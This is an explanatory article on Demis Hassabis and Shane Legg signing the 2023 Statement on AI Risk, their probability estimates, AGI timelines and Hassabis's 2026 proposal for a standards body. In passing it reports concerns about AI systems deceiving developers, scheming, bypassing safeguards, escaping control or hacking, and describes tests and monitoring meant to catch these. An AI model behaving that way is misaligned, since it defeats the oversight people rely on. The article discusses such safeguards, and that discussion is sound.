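# Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

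## What did Hassabis and Legg sign in May 2023, and what does the sentence claim?

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. Several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed it, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

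When they signed, Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind and Legg was its chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist. Definitions of AGI vary. DeepMind defines it as an AI system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Roose's *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) defines it more loosely as AI that can match or exceed human performance at a wide variety of tasks.

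Legg still holds the same post. Hassabis gave his up on 5 August 2026 to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a formal step away from daily management and towards AGI strategy and science. Since September 2026, Hassabis and Legg have also led the DeepMind Institute with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The institute studies what AGI would mean for society.

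### The release and the names

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set out two aims. Experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and CAIS hoped that a short text would open up the discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A researcher who worries about extinction, but thinks colleagues would find the worry silly, can see those colleagues' names among the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed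 their concerns only in private. That description does not fit Legg well, since he had discussed the risk in a published interview in 2011.

Hendrycks also said the statement was short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about the nature of the risks or the remedies. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and he told *Fortune* that people might object to small details in a longer text. Meyer (2023) was more critical, arguing in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that the lack of detail attracted the heads of AI companies because it talked up their technology and left their options open.

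The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The text then reached the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Roose counted more than 350 signatories from the AI field on the day of release, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

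By the next day, more than thirty people had signed the statement with Google DeepMind as their affiliation. They included Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer; David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo; and several people who work on AI safety full time, such as Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna. Manyika signed from elsewhere in Google, as did Marian Rogers Croak, a vice-president responsible for its work on responsible AI. Suleyman, the third founder of DeepMind, signed as head of another company, Inflection AI.

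The Center for AI Safety pointed out in the press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, and Roose noted the absence of Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A 2024 copy of the center's list of signatories does include one research scientist from Meta AI.

The press release mentions Hassabis twice but not Legg. CAIS was picking out notable signatories there, so the omission doesn't show whether Legg signed before the launch or after it. Two early copies of the list show that he had signed by the day after the release at the latest. Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, pasted the top of the list, with Legg ninth, into a post to an Australian mailing list on the evening of 31 May, local time. The Internet Archive saved the Center for AI Safety page about two and a half hours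 later, with Legg in the same place. He is now twelfth because CAIS has since added three names above his, including Bill Gates.

### What a signer affirms

The 2023 statement concerns only extinction risk, the chance that all humans die. Many writers on the subject prefer the broader term "existential risk", which also covers permanent ruin that leaves survivors, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

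Anyone who signs in good faith accepts only that the chance of human extinction from AI is above zero, that people can lower it, and that doing so should be among the world's priorities. The sentence gives no probability or date. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of release that it also left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do so.

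Even the words "from AI" leave a good deal of room. DW summarised four routes to disaster that Bengio had described shortly before:

- a malicious person instructs an AI system to do harm;
- people give a system a badly specified goal;
- a system adopts a harmful subgoal on the way to a goal that was acceptable;
- something like evolutionary pressure makes AI systems behave more selfishly.

A signer may find one of these plausible and dismiss the rest. Signers can disagree just as widely about policy, with some wanting governments to license AI developers and others preferring to leave safety to the developers.

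CAIS went further in the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which readers will naturally take to mean that the two risks are about equally large. The signed sentence compares the priority that each problem deserves, which depends on how likely the disaster is, how much it would destroy and how much extra effort would help. Someone can think nuclear war much more likely than extinction from AI and still sign, because a nuclear war might leave many survivors, while extinction would leave none. The word "alongside" does not mean equal rank either. Roose's opening line, which describes AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, is closer to the headline than to the text that Hassabis and Legg signed.

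People in the field informally call the probability that a person assigns to a catastrophe caused by AI their p(doom). These figures are often hard to compare because people may differ on whether they mean extinction or any lasting disaster, whether they are considering the next ten years or all of the future, and whether they assume that somebody builds AGI or include the chance that nobody does. A person could sign the 2023 statement without having a p(doom), and people with very different figures could all sign it.

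The figures below are illustrative and are not anyone's estimates. The expected number of deaths (the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability) is the chance of extinction multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people alive. The last column is that number divided by 100, as if the risk were spread evenly over a century.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year over a century |
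|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million |
| 50% | 4 billion | 40 million |

Eight million expected deaths is enough for many people to call a problem a global priority, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1% has a reason to sign, as does someone who puts it at 50%. But someone who spreads the 0.1% over a hundred years gets 80,000 expected deaths a year, and may well decide that other problems come first. Legg's range of 5% to 50%, from the 2011 interview, easily fits the sentence, and so does Hassabis's "non-zero", as long as he thinks the number is not negligible.

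Signers may have reasons beyond the expected deaths of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and some people count that as part of the loss. If a signer adds, again purely for illustration, 80 billion people who would otherwise be born, the total at stake becomes 88 billion lives, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8.8 million. Other signers may use no numbers and reason that, because the harm would be irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is, it makes sense to take protective steps before anyone has a good estimate.

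Someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is zero, or too small to be worth the effort of reducing, could not honestly sign the statement. A signature therefore implies that the signer puts the chance above some minimum. The statement doesn't specify that minimum, which depends on what the signer values and over what period.

### Two texts that asked for more

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit concerned with AI, had published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for shared safety protocols overseen by independent auditors,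 new regulatory authorities and legal liability for harm that AI causes. These demands were specific enough for anyone to judge six months later whether a laboratory had complied, which is not possible with the May statement.

To support the claim that leading laboratories acknowledge profound risks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited in that letter a January 2023 interview in which Hassabis had urged caution. Neither his name nor Legg's is among the signatories in a PDF that FLI produced on 5 May 2023. The PDF gives only a sample of the most prominent names from a total of 27,565, so it does not prove that they didn't sign. But the sample includes three DeepMind researchers, Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, and it would be odd to leave out two founders of the company if they had signed. All three researchers also signed the 2023 statement.

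Press coverage offers some evidence that Hassabis did not sign the pause letter. Meyer wrote that the CAIS list included many leading figures who had "sat out" the earlier letter, and Hassabis was one of the first he named. If either man's name did appear on an early version of the pause letter, it would need checking. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text got out on social media too soon and that people maliciously added false names before FLI tightened its procedure.

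The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". FLI listed human extinction among its concerns, along with the loss of jobs, freedom and control.

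The 2025 statement closely resembles the 2023 one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the 2025 text as building on earlier letters such as CAIS's own, and FLI reused CAIS's phrase about creating common knowledge of a "growing number of experts and public figures". In 2023 the phrase referred to people who take severe risks seriously, while in 2025 it referred to people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", which someone in the first group need not do.

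Almost 65,000 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute described the response in its newsletter, and the total has since passed 134,000. The newsletter singles out Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed in 2023, and mentions researchers from Google DeepMind without naming them. It names neither Hassabis nor Legg. As with the pause letter, only some signatories are named, so this is weaker evidence that the two men didn't sign than their absence from the full list would be.

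## What probabilities had Legg given, and what do they mean?

Legg gave his best-known estimate of the risk of extinction in 2011, twelve years before he signed the statement. Alexander Kruel, who was collecting researchers' opinions on the dangers of AI for an online forum, had emailed him eight questions. Legg put the chance of extinction at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". People still quote that range, usually without the question he was answering.

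### The 2011 interview

Kruel asked what probability Legg gave to "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI", where "negative" meant human extinction and "extremely negative" meant human suffering. He also wrote this as P(negative consequences | badly done AI), a conditional probability that means the chance of those consequences if somebody builds AI badly. Kruel did not explain what would count as "badly done".

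Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and technology would play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction "within a year of something like human level AI" and extinction within a million years. He wrote of the one-year case, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering "quite unlikely", because he thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

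Legg ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen "a close second", though he admitted that he knew little about pathogens. Kruel had told him to assume that nobody did anything to reduce these risks, so the ranking doesn't account for any such efforts.

Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk but doubted that money alone would help. He thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, and that the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

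Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that people can study possible designs and check that they are safe without trying to build AGI.

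Legg had taken a similar position in 2009, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he understood it, the institute believed that only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. Legg thought that relying on one such project meant "almost certain failure". He preferred to fund several promising teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and concentrate on making a particular design safe once one team made serious progress. This plan works only if there is enough time after serious progress to make the design safe before it becomes dangerous.

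### What the 5% to 50% refers to

Legg's range is narrower in scope than a plain p(doom). It covers only the first year or so after something like human-level AI, so a disaster that took five years to unfold would not count. It is also conditional on such AI arriving. It is unclear whether Legg was still assuming, as Kruel had asked him to, that people build the AI badly.

Legg may well have been assuming that the AI was badly built. Kruel had stated that condition twice, in words and in notation, and Legg did not reject it. If he kept it, his numbers are estimates of how deadly badly built AI would be, and they don't cover how likely people are to build it badly. The low end would then mean that humanity survives the first year 19 times out of 20 even if the AI is badly built.

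On the other hand, Legg had changed Kruel's question to one about timing. His remark about the next million years was plainly not limited to badly done AI, and he gave the range soon afterwards without mentioning design. If he had dropped that condition, the range is his chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI, however well or badly people build it. This reading fits his wording slightly better, but he was answering an emailed questionnaire and may not have chosen every word carefully.

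The choice makes a large difference to the overall risk. Suppose that human-level AI does arrive, and that only badly done AI causes extinction. If Legg kept the condition, then

P(extinction) = P(extinction | badly done AI) × P(badly done AI).

Legg gave no figure for the last term, so the values in the left-hand column are only examples.

| Chance that people build human-level AI badly | Overall risk if Legg's figure is 5% | Overall risk if Legg's figure is 50% |
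|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

The overall risk matches the famous range only in the bottom row, which assumes that people are certain to build the AI badly. The table leaves out the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, but that changes little for Legg, who told Kruel he was 90% confident it would arrive by 2050.

One person's estimate can change a lot when a condition is attached. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, AI Impacts' table of published estimates, lists two from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. In 2020 he put the probability of an existential risk from AI at 5%. In 2021 he gave 33% to 70% for extinction if "literally no one" tried to address the problems. Existential risk and extinction are not quite the same, but the condition probably explains most of the gap.

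Kruel later reworded his question, asking other researchers for the chance of human extinction within 100 years as a result of AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. The new version specified the period and made the condition clearer, but their answers are therefore not comparable with Legg's.

### How later lists quote him

One widely consulted online table of p(doom) figures gives Legg "c. 5–50%", next to his present job title, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, and the date 23 May 2025. The figure's source is the 2011 interview, and the date is only the day an editor looked it up. Legg gave the estimate twelve years before signing the 2023 statement, but a reader of the table would naturally conclude that he gave it two years after.

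The editors also leave out the one-year window, the words "badly done" and Legg's comment that nobody had a good estimate, although they add notes to some other entries. For example, they note that the figure for Geoffrey Irving, a former DeepMind researcher, applies only if somebody creates artificial superintelligence. Another online collection quotes Legg's "number 1 risk" remark but cuts the part about an engineered pathogen, which makes AI seem further ahead of other dangers than he suggested.

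AI Impacts took more care in its own table, which does not include Legg. The table has a column for exactly what each person was estimating, and it marks conditional figures that are not the person's best guess. AI Impacts warns readers to treat such numbers as glimpses of someone's thinking at one moment, which is also a sensible way to treat Legg's 2011 email.

### Whether so wide a range says anything

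Legg's range rules out some positions that other people hold, even though its top is ten times its bottom and he introduced it with "I don't know". In the AI Impacts table, James Fodor gives a 0.05% chance that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) permanently dominates humanity, which is a hundredth of Legg's lowest figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a probability of about 1 that AGI kills everyone, about twice Legg's highest figure.

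This defence has limits. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is loose wording, and Legg might not have been shocked by 3% or 60%. If he was assuming that AI is built badly, a reader who sees only a 1% chance of that would get an overall risk of 0.05% to 0.5%. Legg himself probably didn't think the risk was that low, because in his other answers he ranked it first for the century and asked for much more money to reduce it.

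The range may also be wide because Legg was unsure how quickly a human-level system could improve itself to become far more intelligent than people. He told Kruel that the people who understood the system would probably scale it up first. After that, its self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", since extra computing power might bring steeply diminishing returns. Extinction within a year is much easier to imagine if progress is very fast, so it is hard to narrow the range without knowing which outcome to expect.

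### Earlier warnings and timelines

Legg had been thinking about the dangers for some time before Kruel wrote to him. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mainly a mathematical study of ideal agents, but it ends by discussing the broader implications of superintelligence. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is early but undated, he listed the safety of advanced AI among his current interests.

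Legg was more specific in a talk in London on 31 October 2009, which Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common and scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on such a machine. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI" that could guarantee even a superintelligent system would be safe for people. Wood's account contains no probability of extinction, but it explains why Legg might have been thinking about the first year after human-level AI.

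Legg's forecasts for the arrival of AGI are much more precise than his forecast of the risk. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his distribution. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036, as Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. In the 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no war or other disaster held up progress. The midpoint had barely moved, but he now gave more probability to a long delay.

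Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023. He has since divided AGI into levels, which he explained to the mathematician Hannah Fry in a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. Video Highlight's written summary of the episode, *The arrival of AGI*, describes the lowest level, minimal AGI, as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do.

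In September 2026 Legg repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, 凤凰网科技 reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared that AGI was already here, citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Legg thought this was premature. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. On 25 November 2026 he gave a higher figure, about 65%, for minimal AGI before 2028.

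Multiplying that 65% by the old 5% to 50% does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by the end of 2028. The result would be roughly 3% to 33%, but it would combine a 2026 forecast with a 2011 one, and Legg may no longer hold the older view. He also has not said that minimal AGI is the same thing as the "human level AI" of the interview.

### What Legg has said about risk since 2023

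Legg does not appear to have published a newer estimate of extinction risk or explained why he signed the 2023 statement. The Center for AI Safety lists his name and job title but not his reasons. The p(doom) table that misdates his range includes other people's estimates from as late as October 2026, so its editors would probably have replaced his 2011 figure if a newer one were well known.

Legg and Patel did not mention the statement in their interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, though it took place a few months after the statement. Patel also did not ask for a probability of extinction. Legg did say that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. He recalled that the company made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the researcher would work on safety only part-time because he feared harming his career. Legg had described this cultural obstacle to Kruel.

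By 2023 he had a more concrete idea of how to make AGI safe. He thought that containing a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", so developers would have to give it good values from the start. The system should reason step by step about the likely effects of each option, judge them against ethical principles that society has chosen, and let people check its reasoning. Patel pressed him on how anyone could be sure that a system had adopted those principles rather than merely understood them. Legg agreed that this was the challenge. He suggested testing the system's understanding hard before release and monitoring its decisions afterwards, which is a research plan and does not show that the problem is solved.

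Legg was fairly optimistic about the next few years, expecting mostly good applications. He conceded that DeepMind had probably sped up AI capabilities, but argued that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. Patel also asked whether companies should slow down or pause if they had not met safety standards by the time their systems reached certain capabilities. Legg called this "a sensible thing to do" but said it was hard to write down concrete rules. In October 2023 he also discussed building AGI safely with the head of TED, in *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023).

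Legg's most recent public role in the debate is managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. In the launch essay, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that they expected AI to overcome its remaining gaps "soon". They named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Of these concerns, loss of control is the closest to the one Legg had discussed with Kruel. The three directors also predicted that the institute's contributors would disagree and change their minds (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute tells readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view.

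In one of the first essays, Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan discussed the kind of checking that Legg had recommended to Patel. They argued that developers should keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can watch for scheming and deception. 凤凰网科技 reported that they saw a worrying decline in this transparency in GPT-6 Astra and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve it. They thought regulation could help, and that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

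As the institute opened, Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI capabilities were advancing "very, very fast" and must not outrun safety controls. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without pausing releases altogether. Legg called the proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", as quoted by Constantin, but said that people still needed to discuss seriously how to carry it out.

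## How large does Hassabis say the risk is?

Hassabis does not appear to have published a probability of extinction from AI, and he has called exact percentages nonsense. At different times he has said that disaster is unlikely, that the risk is "significant" and that its probability is "non-zero". His view of how soon AI could become dangerous has changed more since 2023 than his view of how large the risk is.

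### Before and after signing

Four months before he signed the 2023 statement, Hassabis gave *Time* an interview for *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute later cited in its pause letter. The dangers *Time* described alongside the interview were mostly forms of misuse. For example, researchers had found that people could easily repurpose a drug-design system to make deadly chemicals.

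Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter. A six-month moratorium "doesn't help", he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), because only the signatories would stop and nobody could check on the rest of the world, including China. He thought a long pause might even make things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a lone programmer might then have a data centre's worth of computing power at home, whereas the present race at least has only a few leading competitors, who know one another.

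He did sign the 2023 statement two months later, after thinking "long and hard". He told Mallaby that he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but that credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He had Yann LeCun's views particularly in mind. Hassabis agreed with LeCun that a safe way to build AI might exist, but he thought that nobody yet knew what it was, and that even if LeCun found it, half the world might still build AI the wrong way. Hassabis thought the statement had worked, because anyone who cited LeCun to dismiss the safety debate would now have to answer Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories.

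This account came out almost three years after the event, so hindsight may have shaped it, but it fits what Hassabis said in a July 2023 podcast interview, The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. The interviewer asked how he reconciled signing the statement with trying to win the AI market. Hassabis called this "a creative tension". He said of the danger, "I don't think it's likely", and added that he didn't know the timescale. He stressed that the question did not concern current technology "or even the next few years". He wanted to use the next five or ten years for research, especially on better tests of what AI systems can do, so that nobody would be starting this work just before AGI arrived.

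Hassabis probably came closest to giving a number when he said, "I don't think it's likely", which most people would take to mean less than 50%. He also told Mallaby, "I suspect the risk is significant". The two statements are compatible, since a 10% chance of extinction would be both unlikely and significant. He expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". In October 2023 he described himself in The Guardian's *The great debate* as "not in the pessimistic camp".

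### "Non-zero"

The hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* asked Hassabis for his p(doom) in February 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the answer in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* (2024), which also covers this interview. Hassabis said the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun showed that nobody knew. He called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk, but said the risk was "non-zero" and that people should prepare for it even if it was relatively small. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

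He said much the same at the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco in December 2025, according to TeamDay's written summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. He called p(doom) "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", but said that any non-zero risk called for "significant resources and attention". The organiser's own report, Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), omits these remarks, so the exact wording depends on TeamDay. The gist is believable because it is similar to his *Hard Fork* answer.

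Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed in 2023. When Royle asked her in August 2026 about the chance of extinction, she said, "It's not zero," and added, "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*). Her answer is a little milder than Hassabis's, because a guess can still be useful. Royle contrasted it with Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

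### Misuse, loss of control and the race

Hassabis often warns about misuse by "bad actors", meaning criminals, terrorists or hostile states. He worries especially about open models, which anyone can download and alter, because they could give dangerous abilities to people who lack the skill to build such a model. In 2023 he told The Verge that this problem had been "quite theoretical" until then. By December 2025, according to Axios, he thought AI-assisted attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now".

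He also warns that developers could lose control of AI systems that act on their own, even if nobody intends harm. In July 2026 he wrote that developers would need strong safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", which would act with little supervision and help build their own successors.

Hassabis's warnings about misuse are weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, because an attack on a city's water supply, for example, could kill many people without threatening the species. Loss of control could lead to extinction more directly, but he described it as "on the horizon", whereas he said cyber risks had already arrived.

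Hassabis thinks competition makes both dangers worse. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026 (transcript in McDowell 2026), he compared the AI companies to players in a prisoners' dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, although all would do better if they cooperated. A company that spends longer on safety releases its product later and falls behind less careful rivals, so every company is tempted to take less care, even though none wants a catastrophe. Hassabis would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer.

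### Is it reasonable to refuse a number?

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses and fires. No such records exist for disasters caused by AGI, and researchers have no agreed model for calculating the probability, so a figure such as 7% would be more precise than anyone can justify.

Giving a number might also mislead the public. Inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Mowshowitz thought Hassabis's declining to give a number was plausibly smart public relations, but not a good way for him to reason in private.

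The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is a weaker excuse, because being unsure which of them to believe still implies a substantial risk. Suppose someone thinks each man is equally likely to be right, and takes LeCun's view to mean a risk of practically zero. Averaging that with Hinton's 10% to 20% gives 5% to 10%. If Hinton has only one chance in ten of being right, the result is still 1% to 2%. These weights are guesses, but to reach one in a million, the person would have to give Hinton no more than about one chance in 100,000.

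Mowshowitz doubted that Hassabis was being fully sincere when he treated the dispute as a sign that nobody knows. Hassabis's conversations with Mallaby give that doubt some support. He told Mallaby that the view that there is nothing to worry about is "pretty crazy given the uncertainties", so he does not seem to find the two sides equally convincing.

"Non-zero" is also very vague, since it covers both one in a million and one in two. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means only 8,000 expected deaths, which few people would call a global priority. Hassabis's word "significant" is more informative. So is his signature, which implies that he thinks the risk deserves the world's attention.

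Anyone who has a view on how fast to build AGI must also be making some rough judgement about the risk. Hassabis's preference for a slower, CERN-like project is an example. Suppose that AGI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a ten-year delay costs 100 million. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points.

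Hassabis has not offered a calculation like this, and his own threshold would probably be lower because he expects specialised AI systems to deliver many of the benefits during the wait. If the delay caused only 1 million deaths a year, the threshold would fall to 0.125 points. Either way, someone who prefers the delay for safety must think the risk is large enough for a slower approach to make a worthwhile difference.

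His decision to keep building AGI is weaker evidence of how large he thinks the risk is. If rivals would build it anyway, his stopping might barely change the risk, so he could put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 30% and still continue. He can also make some decisions without a probability. When Dwarkesh Patel asked in February 2024 what would make him stop training Google's next big model, Hassabis suggested that deception by the system might be one reason to stop, and that the company should ideally pause until it understood the cause. Mowshowitz found this reasonable but generic, and wanted a firmer commitment.

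### The July 2026 proposal

Hassabis set out his most detailed plan for reducing the risk on 14 July 2026, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The plan for AI would work as follows:

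1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight, with most of the money coming from industry. Its board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
2. The body chooses benchmarks that define a "Frontier-class" model. The rules can cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but exempt all others.
3. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.
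4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
5. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). In June the Trump administration had abruptly restricted Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

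The proposed slowdown is less of a reversal of Hassabis's position on the pause letter than it may look, because a standards body would coordinate and monitor the companies, and he had complained that the pause had no one to do this. The body would not address the other danger he saw in a long pause, which was that chips would keep improving in the meantime. Hassabis also did not specify how serious the situation would have to be. The body would need some threshold for acting, such as a probability or a set of test results, and calling the risk "non-zero" does not set one.

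The plan attracted unusually broad support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". He also reported several criticisms. Hassabis does not seem to have answered these critics individually, but his essay and the Axios interview contain partial replies.

One criticism is that a body funded by the industry may be too lenient on it. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority. He also proposed that the body eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies. These measures would help, but the body would still depend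 on the companies for money.

Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis supported outside auditors and wrote that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective. That falls short of a roadmap because it includes no date and no standard for deciding when the tests are good enough.

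Established companies might also use such a system to hold back smaller competitors. The exemption for models below the frontier avoids this problem, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. The exemption would not help a small company whose model reached the frontier, although Hassabis argued that the label would bring prestige.

Kahn pointed out a more serious gap. A government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale in the United States. Hassabis hoped that the American body would lead to shared international standards, but he did not say how to make such a government take part.

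The testing also guards against misuse better than it guards against loss of control. Keeping a dangerous model off the market makes it harder for criminals to get it. But developers could lose control of a self-improving system inside the laboratory, before they submit it for review.

### Have his warnings grown stronger?

Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to "focus on the big picture", according to his message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). On 14 October he described recent hacking by AI agents as "early warning shots". He said the incidents were not major because the systems were not yet very powerful, but that they could become major "next year and the next couple years" without more work on security. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) reported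 that he again called for a certification process that could adapt as the risks changed.

He was talking about hacking, not extinction, so the remark is not a higher estimate of p(doom). It does show that he thinks serious harm is much closer than he did in 2023, when he told The Verge that the dangers in the statement he signed were more than a few years away. His AGI forecasts have also changed, mostly in 2026.

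| Date | What he said about the risk | When he thought AGI might arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Not "likely" | Possibly within ten years | The Verge |
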